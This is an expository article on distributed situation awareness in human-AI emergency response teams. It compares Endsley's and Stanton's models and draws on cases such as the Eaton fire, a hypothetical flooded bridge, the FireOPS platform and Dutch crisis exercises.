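# Distributed situational awareness in human-AI emergency response teams

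## What does a responding team need to know, and who knows which part of it?

Distributed situation awareness describes how a large group of people and tools keeps track of a changing situation when no single member can follow all of it. When a river floods a town or a wildfire reaches a suburb, for example, a fire crew knows what one street looks like, dispatchers know what callers have told them, commanders know where they have sent their crews, and forecasters have estimates of what will happen in the next few hours. Some of the tools are now AI systems, which forecast how the hazard will develop or summarise incoming reports. The response depends on how well people combine this information.

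The idea grew out of a simpler one, situation awareness, which researchers first worked out for one person at a time, often a pilot.

### Three levels of awareness

The usual starting point is human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the things around you that matter to your task, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Endsley (1994), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, treats these as a hierarchy in which each level builds on the one below.

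For example, at level 1, a responder in a town on a rising river perceives that the gauge at the bridge reads 3.6 metres and is rising 20 centimetres an hour, and that a crew has found water across Mill Road. At level 2, she understands that the river is about to cut off a care home behind the embankment, because ambulances can reach it only by Mill Road. At level 3, she projects that if the river keeps rising at this rate, it will top the embankment, at 4.2 metres, in three hours, and ambulances will lose the road well before that. Moving the residents takes two hours, so she should send for boats or high-clearance trucks now, while the home is still dry.

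A newcomer could have the same gauge reading and the same radio message and get no further than level 1. Endsley says that novice power-plant operators and pilots may perceive as much as experts but fail to understand what it means as a whole. She also argues that many bad decisions would have been good if the people making them had been right about the situation. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner. In her view, the crew's mistake was believing that the aircraft was hostile, not their plan to warn a hostile aircraft and then fire.

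The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Endsley draws on, studied experienced commanders at fires and rarely saw them compare options. They mostly recognised the kind of situation they were in and remembered an action that fit it. Accurate situational awareness therefore matters a great deal in emergencies, because a commander who misreads the situation often won't go on to weigh alternatives, which might have exposed the mistake.

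*Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Because this count covers only studies that found the link, we can't tell from it how many others looked for the link and found nothing.

Attention is limited, and Endsley notes that following some things more closely can mean following others less well. Teams therefore divide the work. On her account, a team has good awareness when each member has the awareness their own job requires, which is much less than knowing everything. The boat crew in the flooded town does not need the care home's staffing rota. But the crew, the ambulance dispatcher and the commander all need to know that Mill Road is flooding. If only one of them knows, the team has a gap, however well that person knows it. Shared situation awareness is the overlap in members' awareness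 of the matters their tasks have in common. Researchers dispute whether a team can also be aware of something that none of its members knows.

### Who works where, and what each can see

Responders in the United States, and with local variations in many other countries, use the Incident Command System to organise themselves. Californian fire services developed it after agencies struggled to work together on the wildfires of the 1970s (Boersma and Wolbers, 2021, *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*). It later became part of national doctrine under the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which published the first edition of that doctrine in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017 (FEMA, *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*).

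Crews have the closest but narrowest view of the incident. A boat team knows within seconds that the water in one street is waist-deep and moving, but a row of houses blocks its view of the next street.

Dispatchers answer emergency calls and send out units. They hear from more places than anyone else, and according to FEMA's glossary, the dispatch centre can be the main point of coordination early on, before an emergency operations centre opens. But dispatchers cannot see those places. Ten calls may be about ten separate fires or the same one, and a district with no calls may be safe or empty, or its residents may be asleep or have no phone signal.

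The operations section chief directs the tactical work at the scene, deciding which crews go where and what they do. Information from crews reaches the chief through layers of supervisors. FEMA's student manual *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025) suggests one supervisor for every five subordinates, a guideline that responders can stretch. The Eaton fire, which burned into Altadena near Los Angeles in January 2025, had about 127 fire units by midnight on its first night. At that ratio, they would need about 25 first-line supervisors and five more above them, so a crew's observation would pass through two people before reaching the operations chief. The rules let senior staff exchange information with anyone in the organisation, but orders have to follow the chain.

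An operations chief's location can also keep them from seeing the fire. Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts*, written for the county by the consultancy Citygate Associates in 2026, found that at 12:56 a.m. on the night of the fire, the chief was 1,200 feet below a ridge where the fire front was burning and could not see it or estimate its spread.

The incident commander, who ranks above the operations chief, sets the objectives, approves the plan for the next operational period (anything from an hour to several days) and carries overall responsibility. Where no single agency has the authority or the means to run the incident alone, several can form a unified command, which has no single commander. Representatives of, say, the fire, police and public works departments agree on joint objectives, and each agency keeps its own legal powers. Either way,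 incident command has the broadest view at the scene but gets nearly all of it second-hand. A planning section gathers and evaluates reports and puts the results on maps and status boards, so other people have already selected the information the commander sees there.

The emergency operations centre is away from the scene, in a building or online. Its staff collect and share information, find resources, coordinate agencies and keep elected officials informed. They do not normally command, but they may direct operations when there is no command post at any one scene, as in a snow emergency. They can follow several incidents at once, along with shelters and supplies, but they rely on the command post for information about each scene. In Los Angeles County they also send public alerts. For evacuations, incident command picks the zones, and staff of the county's Office of Emergency Management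 prepare and send the orders. FEMA lists poor communication systems, a shortage of trained people and a lack of shared situation awareness among the common problems between command posts and operations centres.

An agency representative at the command post works for an assisting agency, such as a power company or a neighbouring fire department, and has the authority to decide on that agency's part in the response. The liaison officer, who is on the commander's staff, is the contact point for all the representatives. Representatives know what their agencies can and cannot do, which the commander may not. Each agency's headquarters hears from its representative on a schedule, so its information can be out of date between reports.

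Forecasters, such as meteorologists and flood control specialists, join as what FEMA calls technical specialists. They can predict conditions over a wide area days ahead, but not in local detail. On 31 December 2024, the National Weather Service issued an alert for severe winds and fire weather in Southern California from 7 to 9 January. The Eaton fire started on the evening of the 7th. Such warnings led the fire department to double its staffing, but no weather forecast could have identified the canyon where the fire would begin.

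Boersma and Wolbers report that, in empirical studies, the Incident Command System works best when only a few organisations take part and their staff have enough training and experience. Very large disasters tend to bring in many organisations, some of them new to the system, so it is weakest when the knowledge a team needs is most scattered.

### The sources they work from

The people on a team rely on sources that differ in what they measure and how old the information is by the time someone can use it. Some of these delays have published figures. FireGuard, a US National Guard programme that maps wildfires from satellite and drone heat imagery, produced a new map of the Eaton fire roughly every 15 to 45 minutes. The delay for a radio message or an emergency call depends on how busy the channel is and how many people have to pass the message on.

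| Source | What it measures | Typical delay | Usual blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field report from a crew | Conditions at one place, as trained people there judge them | Seconds to minutes by radio, longer through several supervisors | Anything out of sight of the crew, and places with no crew |
| Emergency call | What a member of the public sees, hears or smells | Minutes after the caller notices, longer when calls queue | Areas where people have left, are asleep or have no signal |
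| Gauge or fixed camera | One quantity, such as water level, or one view | Near-live, or the interval between transmissions | Everything between instruments; the hazard may also destroy the instrument |
| Aircraft | Extent and movement of the hazard over a wide area | Near-live by radio while the aircraft is up | Everything, once wind grounds the aircraft |
| Satellite tracking | Position of the hazard when the satellite takes the image | 15 to 45 minutes between maps for FireGuard | Changes since the last image, and what comes next |
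| Model forecast, including AI forecasts | Nothing directly; it calculates a future state from earlier measurements | Running time plus the age of the inputs | Conditions the model does not cover, such as buildings in many wildfire models |
| AI summary | Nothing directly; it condenses reports that people or sensors have already made | Processing time plus the age of the reports | Whatever nobody reported, and details that the summary drops |

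The sources also depend on one another. A wildfire model needs fresh observations to correct it against the actual fire, and those observations often come from aircraft. In the Eaton fire, wind stopped the flights soon after ignition. According to a synopsis of an earlier review, which Los Angeles County also published, the aircraft flew for only about the first 30 minutes. The Citygate investigation puts the halt at 6:45 p.m., half an hour after ignition, but its log of events records the helicopter coordinator radioing at 6:54 that the fire was pushing hard to the east, with spot fires ahead of the line, and returning to base at 7:18. On either timing, command lost its wide view of the fire, and so its means of checking a spread model, within about an hour of ignition.

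Forecasts and AI summaries, unlike the other sources, contain no new observations. The National Academies committee points out that people and AI systems draw on very different sensors and inputs, and probably interpret them through different models of the world, so they could easily form different pictures of the situation. When a commander compares an AI forecast with a crew's report, the forecast is a calculation from older data and the report is one person's view of one street.

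### What makes a source authoritative

An authoritative source is one that all parties have agreed will settle a question of fact. They make the agreement beforehand, usually for a particular kind of question. US wildfire agencies have a formal version, which the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's glossary entry *Interagency Authoritative Data Source (IADS)* defines as a product or application "designated as the trusted source" for wildland fire data. According to the entry, there may be more than one, and the choice can change.

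Mapping agencies often divide authority by ownership. According to guidance from Arizona's mapping council (AGIC, 2024), the state transport department is the authoritative source for state roads, and local governments are the authoritative sources for their own. The department also publishes a convenient official map that combines both, but that map is not authoritative for local roads. *Authoritative Data for Crises* (UN-GGIM, 2025), from a UN committee of mapping experts, uses a broader test, under which data are authoritative when they are fit for a purpose defined in advance.

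These schemes suit data that change slowly, such as roads and boundaries, but they work less well in a crisis. UN-GGIM observes that urgency leads people to put speed and access ahead of quality, so responders may want different data from those that were fit for purpose before the crisis. Another difficulty is that, for most emergencies, a mix of public and private bodies in several jurisdictions maintains the map data responders need, according to the National Academies' *Successful Response Starts with a Map* (2007).

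Better paperwork would not remove the problem, because the sources measure different things at different times. Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. a commander has a heat map from 1:30 with the fire front on a ridge, a radio message from 1:55 about a house on fire half a mile downhill, and a forecast that puts the front among the houses by 4:00. All three can be correct. The house may have caught fire from a fallen power line, which Citygate's investigators think was the most likely cause of many of the early fires ahead of the front in Altadena. If the team declared the heat map authoritative, the commander would know where the front was at 1:30 but still not know whether to clear the neighbourhood.

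In *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface*, FEMA defines command as directing, ordering or controlling "by virtue of explicit statutory, regulatory, or delegated authority". This authority lets an incident commander decide what the crews will do next, and everyone on the scene has good reason to go along with the decision, but it does not give the commander a better view of the fire. During the Eaton fire, incident command chose which zones to evacuate without FireGuard's maps, which were not available to it that night. Los Angeles County's investigators had the maps a year later and used them to work out where the fire front had been.

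## Can a team be aware of something that no single member knows?

Human-factors researchers have given two main answers. Endsley says no, arguing that awareness exists only in people's minds, so a team is aware only of what its members are aware of. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues say yes, because they treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Which view an emergency service adopts affects what it tries to fix after a failure, and whether it treats an AI forecast as a source of information or as holding some of the system's awareness itself.

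### Awareness in people's minds

According to Endsley, a team's awareness consists of the awareness each member needs for their own job, and members need the same understanding only where their jobs overlap. The National Academies committee adopted her definitions.

The committee cites several studies in which team awareness or shared awareness predicted how well teams performed. It also lists as an advantage that researchers have well-developed measures of awareness but not of looser ideas such as shared mental models.

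### Awareness in the system

Stanton's group built on distributed cognition, an approach that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed by watching people do technical work together. In his best-known study, sailors worked out the position of a US Navy ship near the coast. Two of them took bearings on landmarks from either side of the ship, another wrote down the bearings they telephoned in, and another drew the bearings on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. Close to shore, one person could not have done all this fast enough. The chart helped too, because drawing the lines meant that nobody had to do the geometry in their head. *Distributed Situation Awareness*, Salmon's doctoral thesis (2008), opens with a passage in which Hutchins argues that nobody can infer the results of such work from the properties of the individuals alone, however well they know those individuals.

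*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) applied this way of thinking to awareness. Its example is a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. The analyser senses a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. A firefighter reads the display, decides the level is dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause, concludes the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander has not seen the reading, and nobody has described the whole situation to anybody else.

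One definition of distributed situation awareness is "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is activated when someone or something is using it for the task at hand. A firefighter deciding whether to leave a building may know when it was built, but that knowledge is not activated if it plays no part in the decision.

Stanton and colleagues develop the theory in six tenets. Both people and equipment can hold awareness. Different holders have different views of the same scene, and how far those views overlap depends on their goals. Communication can be wordless, like the pause in the doorway. One holder can make up for a gap in another's awareness, as the analyser does for a firefighter who has not noticed the gas. Finally, awareness holds together a system whose parts are only loosely connected.

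On this theory, members' pieces of awareness must be compatible, meaning that they fit together without contradiction, but they need not be identical. *Is it really better to share* uses case studies to show that members of the same team differ in their awareness. The pieces stay compatible through ongoing transactions, which are exchanges in which one holder's awareness updates another's. A radio message is a transaction, and so is a glance at a gauge. Each listener takes from a message what their own task requires, so an engineer and a police officer can learn different things from the same words.

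Stanton and colleagues therefore doubt that more sharing is always better. They argue that extra reporting can activate knowledge nobody needs for the task, delay action and put too much weight on some channels. For example, a commander who asks every crew for a full description of its surroundings every ten minutes will learn more, but the crews will spend less time on the rescue.

They also propose that the links between holders matter more than the holders themselves. To use the links, each member needs some awareness of who else is likely to know what. This resembles an earlier idea from psychology, transactive memory, a term Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s for the way couples and work groups divide up remembering. One partner keeps track of the bills and the other keeps track of the birthdays, and each knows to ask the other.

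People build up this knowledge of one another by living or working together, which is a problem for emergency teams that form overnight. According to the National Academies committee, members of such teams may be in different places, work different shifts, use different terms and have unclear lines of communication, and they often have little idea what their teammates can do. Formal roles make up for some of this, because a newcomer who knows nobody at a command post can still look for the operations section chief. Roles help less when the newcomer does not realise that what she has seen would matter to somebody else.

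### A knowledge network for a flooded bridge

Stanton and colleagues draw a system's awareness as a network. They tried the method in a simulated operations room of a Type 23 frigate, a British warship, at a naval training centre. An observer plugged into crew members' consoles to hear the radio traffic, and the researchers interviewed an expert about the decisions the crew had to make. They took the main content words, such as "threat", "weapons" and "radar", from the expert's answers and joined them with simple relations such as "has" or "infers".

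The resulting network had 64 pieces of knowledge, called knowledge objects, 12 of which had five or more links. The active objects changed during the mission. For example, intelligence mattered only during planning, while the enemy's intent mattered in five of the seven phases. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the system as a whole held all the relevant knowledge and that each person had a partial view of it, although two senior officers passed on most of the information.

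The network for a flood can be much smaller. Suppose that at 1:00 a.m. the river gauge at the town's bridge reads 3.6 metres and the water is rising 20 centimetres an hour. Ambulances cross the bridge to reach the hospital. The town normally closes it at 4.0 metres, which the river will reach at 3:00 a.m.

| Time | Piece of knowledge | Who or what activates it | Link to the next holder |
|---|---|---|---|
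| 1:00 | The river is at 3.6 metres and rising 20 centimetres an hour | Gauge | Live reading on the bridge engineer's screen |
| 1:05 | Branches are piling up against the middle pier | Boat crew | Radio to the operations section chief, who phones the engineer |
| 1:15 | With the branches there, the bridge is safe only up to 3.8 metres, which the river will reach at 2:00 | Bridge engineer | Phone call to the police officer at the command post |
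| 1:20 | Police will close the bridge at 2:00 | Police officer | Phone call to the ambulance dispatcher |
| 1:25 | From 2:00, ambulances must take the northern road, which adds 25 minutes | Ambulance dispatcher | Radio to the drivers |

As a network, it looks like this:

```
River level (gauge) --------+
                            +--> Safe limit --> Closing time --> Ambulance route
Branches at pier (crew) ----+    (engineer)     (police)         (dispatcher)
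```

By 1:25 the team has responded correctly to the branches, yet no member could explain the whole response. The dispatcher has not heard about the branches, the engineer does not know which way the ambulances go, and the boat crew does not know that the bridge is going to close. The word "bridge" also means slightly different things to them. To the engineer it is a structure under load, to the police officer a road to block, and to the dispatcher a 25-minute saving. These views are compatible, and in Stanton's sense the system is aware that ambulances must change their route because branches have piled up against a pier. Endsley could answer that each step is one person's awareness, and that these do not add up to a further awareness belonging to the group.

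Now suppose the operations section chief is busy and never phones the engineer. The crew knows about the branches but not what they do to the bridge, while the engineer knows what branches would do but not that there are any. She keeps the usual limit, so the bridge stays open until 3:00, an hour after it has become unsafe. Between them, the team's members still have all the knowledge needed to close it in time.

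If the chief does phone but the police officer forgets to call the dispatcher, the failure comes later and is less severe. The bridge closes on time, but an ambulance carrying a patient reaches the barrier at 2:10 and has to turn back.

Both theories count these as failures of awareness, but they suggest different repairs. An analyst following Endsley would list what the dispatcher's job requires and put road closures on her screen. An analyst following Stanton would ask who should have called the dispatcher, whether that person knew she needed the news, and whether it could have reached her another way. Stanton's approach suits the branches better. The boat crew sees them only as an obstacle to steer around, so a list of what the crew needs for its own job would not show that the engineer needs to hear about them.

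### Can a device be aware of anything?

Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, rejected the theory of distributed awareness, arguing that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. She argued that Salmon and his colleagues had confused awareness with its sources, such as displays and computers, and that equipment could be aware only if it were an independent decision maker.

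Stanton and colleagues originally claimed that devices have awareness at least in the sense of being "holders of contextually-relevant information", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. They allowed that each might supply just one of Endsley's three levels of awareness, with the analyser perceiving, the firefighter understanding and the commander projecting. On this interpretation, the dispute over the gas analyser is mostly about the word "awareness", since both sides agree that the device holds a reading and that the firefighter depends on it. Some of Endsley's critics go further and argue that people have always used tools to extend their thinking, so a theory confined to the head misses part of how thinking happens. This is a good reason to include the analyser in a study of the crew, but it does not show that the analyser is aware of the gas.

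Endsley also objected that if awareness belongs to the system, then a system seems to have enough of it as long as the necessary knowledge is somewhere inside. That would be a bad standard, because the team that left the bridge open had all the knowledge it needed. Defenders of the systems view reply that she has misunderstood it. They say awareness emerges as people and tools work together, so a fact that only one boat crew knows is not yet part of the system's awareness. The 2006 definition supports them, since it covers only activated knowledge.

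This kind of awareness is still hard to score. Researchers who follow Endsley can ask each team member what is happening and compare the answers with the facts. A knowledge network shows what knowledge people used and how it travelled, but not whether it was right. If the boat crew had mistaken a shadow for branches, the network would look the same. In 2006, Stanton and colleagues were still aiming for measures that could predict performance, and they thought such networks were probably best drawn after the event.

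Endsley's approach is also difficult to apply here because it needs an accepted truth to score against. Experimenters know that truth in a simulator they control, but nobody knows it during a real flood, and investigators may need months to establish it.

Critics also worry about blame. Accident reports now commonly cite "loss of situation awareness" and tend to attribute it to the last person who could have acted. According to these critics, when a Canadian court convicted a ferry officer in 2013, prosecutors had argued that he neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. An inquiry into the ambulance at the barrier could fault the dispatcher in the same way, though she had no means of knowing that the bridge was closed. Endsley's definitions don't require this, since an analyst using them can also conclude that others failed to inform her. A purely system-level explanation has the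 opposite weakness, because it can leave nobody responsible for the missing phone call.

Several reviews have tried to settle the dispute. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* compares three views, that awareness is in the mind, in the objects people use, or in the interaction between the two, and favours the third as the most comprehensive. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, instead recommend matching the model to the problem. On that advice, someone designing a display for a single pilot would use an individual model, while someone studying a flood response with six agencies would use a systems model. Most of the support for the systems view comes from people who helped to develop it, but choosing a model to suit the problem doesn't require accepting that devices are aware.

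### Where an AI forecast fits

Endsley treats an AI forecast as a source of information. When a river model predicts that the water will reach 4.2 metres at 4:00, the team's awareness improves only when somebody reads the prediction and understands what it means for the town. To find out whether the forecast is helping, one would ask the commander what she expects to happen, how old the model's data are and when the model tends to be wrong.

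For Stanton, the forecast holds part of the picture, in the same modest sense as the gas analyser. This view draws attention to what the forecast is missing. Stanton, Salmon and Walker cite Air France Flight 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In their terms, the aircraft's systems were not aware of its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. This gap in the equipment's information left the pilots not knowing why the autopilot had disconnected or what to do with the controls.

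A river model that last received gauge data at midnight has a similar gap at 1:00, and so does anyone who relies on it. Endsley's theory suggests showing the commander how old the data are. Stanton's suggests also checking the links into the model, including who sends it new readings and whether it can use a report of branches at the pier. An emergency service would do well to adopt both measures.

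The National Academies committee uses Endsley's definitions but ends up close to Stanton on this point. It argues that an AI teammate will need a current model of the task and may also need models of the people it works with and of its own limitations, so that it can alert people when they should step in. The committee calls this last model self-awareness, meaning only that the system tracks its own performance, without implying that it is conscious.

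*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) also treats awareness as running in both directions, and argues against the view that transparency means information flowing only from an AI system to a human observer. It adds that people maintain awareness most easily in conversation, where they can respond at once, and less easily when work stretches over time. Large emergencies last many shifts, so a response team's awareness depends heavily on handovers.

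*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) notes that some of what a person knows about a task is hard to break down into separate, checkable facts, and that people pass it on as rules of thumb or experience. For example, a bridge engineer can easily send a model the river level, but it would be much harder to send her feeling that the middle pier has never behaved like the others, and that feeling might matter more.

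### What studies of disaster response have found

Although the theory's first example was a fire crew, researchers have rarely tested it on disasters. A structured search of the literature on multi-agency emergency response found only one study that used the theory's established methods. The nearest evidence came from other kinds of control work. In a case study of energy distribution, for example, *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* (2006) found that the people involved had "disparate but complementary" awareness, as the theory predicts. Findings like this show that specialists know different things, but not that a team does better when its members' knowledge overlaps less.

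The most direct test so far is O'Brien's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of the Sunshine Coast, *Using Distributed Situation Awareness to Understand and Enhance Multi-Agency Emergency Response*. It contains three studies: one of a past disaster response, one of a live training exercise and one of what could go wrong in a generic model of a response. Each represents the response as three networks, which show how tasks depend on one another, who communicates with whom, and what information they use. The third uses a "broken links" version of this method, in which the analyst cuts connections in the model and works out what would follow.

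O'Brien found that failures to pass information between tasks had more severe consequences than failures between agents. In the bridge example, if the engineer cannot reach the police officer by phone, she can try one of his colleagues or ask the operations section chief to pass on the message. But if no step in the response passes the bridge inspection result to ambulance route planning, having more people to phone will not help, because nobody knows that a call is needed. Emergency services should therefore check what each task needs from the others before buying more radios. However, these severities are predictions from a generic model, and it would be useful to check them against records of real disasters.

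O'Brien also found that social media played an influential role in building and maintaining awareness, so a study that covers only the command post will miss some of the sources that responders' awareness depends on.

O'Brien's studies confirmed some of the tenets of distributed situation awareness, but others needed modification. Stanton had reported in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, a decade after the original paper, that the tenets remained robust. O'Brien's finding deserves more weight for emergency work because she set out to test the tenets in that setting.

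Researchers outside this theory have reached a similar view of where awareness breaks down. *Technologies enabling situational awareness during disaster response* (2022), a systematic review, identifies the main constraints as unreliable and badly delayed communications, slow analysis, and sensor networks that do not connect to shared platforms. Most of these are faults in how information is passed along, and the review concludes that existing technology could fix many of them.

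The idea of distributed awareness has also changed as disaster researchers have taken it up. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, count AI models among the contributors, along with fire services, police and sensor networks. In their example, a mapping specialist sees water rising near an electricity substation, crews report washed-out roads and an operations centre tracks space in shelters. They say that awareness becomes distributed only when such pieces "synchronize into a collective model", and they expect this to happen in a common operational picture. This is closer to Endsley's shared awareness than to the position of Stanton and colleagues, who warned in 2006 that people who all tried to share their separate views could end up confused or misled.

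## What does a common operational picture share, and what does it leave out?

Agencies that respond to an emergency together often keep a common operational picture, a shared display or document that describes the incident, usually with a map and status lists. It can show many facts to many people, but only facts that a person or device has entered. It conveys much less well what those facts mean for each agency's work.

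Researchers define a common operational picture differently. Steen-Tveit's (2022) doctoral thesis on Norwegian emergency services, *From Common Operational Picture to Common Situational Understanding*, lists eight descriptions from the literature. Some describe a screen showing positions and resources, and one describes a mental model. Steen-Tveit concludes that the picture consists of factual information, which agencies then have to interpret.

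### How people and machines build the picture

In *FireOPS*, Wallner, Riegler and colleagues (2026) describe a platform of the same name that volunteer firefighters built for the Austrian district of Perg. It has five layers of information. The alerting layer sends alarms to volunteers' phones and lets them answer "coming" or "not coming". Another layer gives incident details and directions. A live map shows incidents, units, vehicles, hydrants and weather, and a district overview shows which municipalities are busiest. The last layer holds reference material, such as operating manuals and hazardous-materials sheets.

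Some of the information in a common operational picture barely changes during an incident, so a fire service can load it beforehand. Steen-Tveit calls this information static and gives buildings and roads as examples. Dynamic information, such as the location of casualties or roadblocks, needs a live feed or someone to type it in. FireOPS copies its personnel and vehicle records from the fire service's management software, but volunteers have to report for themselves whether they are coming.

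Alarms now reach FireOPS through two channels. When a dispatcher pages a brigade by radio, a receiver in the fire station picks up the page and forwards it to FireOPS. The dispatcher's entry also goes to a provincial server, which FireOPS checks every ten seconds. The software acts on whichever message arrives first and removes the duplicate, so that one fire does not appear twice on the map. Because both messages come from the same dispatcher, they count as only one report of a fire.

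According to Wallner and colleagues, the provincial server slows down when the whole region is busy, but the radio pages keep arriving. The second channel protects only the intake, because alerts to phones still depend on FireOPS's central servers and the mobile network. If a station loses its connection, its display keeps showing alarms, and the software reconciles the records later. Until then, the station and the district command may see different maps.

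Treurniet and Wolbers (2020) explain in *Codifying a crisis* that each team in the Dutch national crisis system maintains a view of the incident from its own professional perspective and shares it with the other teams. An information manager at the scene maintains the field commander's view. Another information manager, with a command team elsewhere, checks that the views are consistent. The system records who changed each field and when, which preserves part of an entry's provenance.

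Access rights determine who can see or change the common operational picture, and they can exclude people who need it. After a gas explosion in the Dutch town of Alphen aan den Rijn in 2010, the command team at the scene had no access to the national system.

Agencies also need to agree on what to enter and how to draw it. Researchers on the Norwegian INSITU project identify three obstacles: nobody has a systematic overview of which information is critical in each kind of crisis, agencies have no common map interface with standard symbols, and the professions use different terms. Rød, Munkvold and colleagues add that developers often design these maps around the technology and fail to capture what users need.

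### What was missing in the 2024 flood

In September 2024 a storm system brought days of rain to Upper Austria and flooded parts of Perg district. Wallner and colleagues analysed the district's log for 14 to 17 September, which lists 233 incidents, 91 of them on the first day. The log also has 630 dispatch records, of which 255 are alerts to brigades and 375 are dispatches of individual vehicles. The district command centre and 27 brigades were using FireOPS, which was still a pilot.

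FireOPS's developers report that its map helped commanders most, because it showed every active incident, every dispatched unit and the load on each municipality in one place. Much of the rest of the platform had not been built yet. Commanders could not see which volunteers were coming, so they phoned station chiefs or waited for radio check-ins. Units from brigades outside the pilot could not open the map. The platform had only one alarm channel. At briefings, commanders shared the map on smartphones around a table.

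The developers have since added the "coming" button, the second alarm channel and large station displays, and they released the app to the public in December 2025. They also built an AI assistant that searches about 27,000 fire-service documents, because crews had been looking up answers about pumps and hazardous materials in paper manuals. The assistant is not yet in regular use, and the developers have not measured how often it gives wrong answers.

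The log also looks more complete than it is. Half the vehicles with usable times arrived within nine minutes, and a tenth took more than 51. But crews had to send an arrival code from the vehicle, which was a new routine at the time, and 113 of the 375 dispatches have no arrival time. Five more have an arrival time earlier than the dispatch time. The departure times are even less reliable, because 373 of the 375 are identical to the dispatch time, which indicates that the software copied it. A map using that field would have shown almost every vehicle on the road as soon as the dispatcher called it, including any still waiting for a driver, whereas a blank field would have shown the commander that the departure time was unknown.

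Wallner and colleagues do not claim that FireOPS made the response faster or better, and they had no comparison that could show it. They also developed the system and are members of the district fire command. Their log suggests that brigades rarely needed a shared picture at a single scene, since only 11 of the 226 incidents with vehicle records drew vehicles from more than one brigade. For the other 215, the map's main use would have been to help the district command decide where to send people next.

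### A warehouse or a trading zone?

Better software can fill gaps like these, but it helps less when everyone has a fact and not everyone sees why it matters. *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (Wolbers and Boersma, 2013) contrasts two ways of thinking about the picture. One is the "information warehouse" view, in which agencies put facts into a store and each user takes out what they need. Wolbers and Boersma find this view in American national doctrine, which defines the picture in terms of gathering and distributing information so that people on and off the scene have the same facts. If the response goes wrong, the natural remedy on this view is more complete data and faster access.

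Wolbers and Boersma prefer to think of a common operational picture as a "trading zone", a term from the historian of science Peter Galison. Specialists in a trading zone work out exchanges although they do not share a language or agree on everything. In an emergency, a fire officer and a police officer may bargain over the size of an evacuation zone, and each has to explain what a given size would mean for their own crews. Other definitions also include more than a store of facts, and one requires an accurate transactive memory of who knows what, but Wolbers and Boersma object that these definitions do not explain how people reach a shared understanding.

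In their opening example, a fire officer at a training session found that asbestos was part of the incident, took measurements and had the street decontaminated. The officer representing the municipality learned of it late and was annoyed, because asbestos starts a new procedure and he wanted a hazardous-materials expert at the scene as soon as possible. He said he would have responded differently if he had known earlier, and imagined asking the fire officer, "You didn't know this was relevant for us?"

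The warehouse view explains part of this. If the fire officer had entered "asbestos" into a shared picture straight away, the municipal officer could have called his expert. But the fire officer had to realise that it was worth reporting. He had measured the asbestos and cleaned it up, as a fire service does, and to him the matter may have looked closed. To see that it wasn't, he needed to know something about the municipality's job. Even a prompt entry, such as "asbestos found, street decontaminated", could have misled a reader into thinking that nothing was left to do.

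Wolbers and Boersma observed ten exercises at Dutch field command centres, where police, fire, medical and municipal officers meet under a field commander. They recorded the conversations, then interviewed eight officers and showed them parts of what they had said. The paper analyses three of the exercises.

In one exercise, a man had opened the gas valve on his oven and tried to cause an explosion in a block of flats. The fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres. The others noted the figure but found that the circle contained a school, a building site and a railway. The police officer later said that he had too few people to seal the area and could not reach some of the side roads by car. The fire officer had said in the meeting that anything less than 500 metres was inadvisable, but he explained in his interview that the distance was a precaution, which he could later reduce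 to 100 or 200 metres. A map with a 500-metre circle would have been accurate, but it would have left out that the distance was provisional and that the police could not enforce it. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives thought 100 metres was plenty, and the team used that.

In another exercise, a cargo ship leaked toxic gas condensate close to a fishing boat full of injured tourists, with ambulance crews already on board. A liaison officer from the Dutch waterworks reported the leak, and the fire officer ordered a water screen to shield the victims. He thought this gave everyone enough time. The medical officer thought she had to hurry, because the boat would be unsafe again as soon as the screen failed. She gave up on sorting patients by urgency and wanted every available vessel to take people off immediately, which would bring at least 60 victims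 ashore together. The entry "water screen in place" in a common operational picture would have been true, but the two officers would have drawn opposite conclusions from it about how much time they had.

The third exercise was a hostage-taking at a school. The medical officer asked how old the pupils were, because hospitals treat an eleven-year-old very differently from a seventeen-year-old. Nobody knew, and the team moved on to how many pupils were inside, settling on 27. The medical officer didn't ask again, so the team passed on the number without the ages, and hospitals might have had to find children's doctors at short notice.

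The researchers chose these cases because the negotiations were especially clear, so the cases do not show how often such misunderstandings happen. Officers in an exercise are also safe from the consequences of a bad decision. But official reports on real Dutch incidents describe similar disputes. During a heath fire in 2010, for example, police and fire officers had trouble agreeing on whether and when to block a smoky motorway.

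### From a common picture to a common understanding

Steen-Tveit and Munkvold (2021), in *From common operational picture to common situational understanding*, use interviews with Norwegian emergency managers, audio logs and public documents to distinguish these two concepts, which are often confused. A common operational picture is a basis for deciding what to do. Common situational understanding comes later and requires agencies to know one another's tasks, trust and respect one another, and have shared communication tools. A team can therefore have a good common picture and still misunderstand the incident.

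Steen-Tveit describes an exercise in which one organisation treated the event as an ordinary traffic accident while others treated it as an ongoing violent attack. If an organisation mistook a real attack for an accident, it would send too few people and the wrong equipment.

Treurniet and Wolbers looked for the same problem in three real emergencies in Alphen aan den Rijn. They sorted the messages into facts, interpretations of the facts, and implications for other people's interests. The shared picture contained mostly facts.

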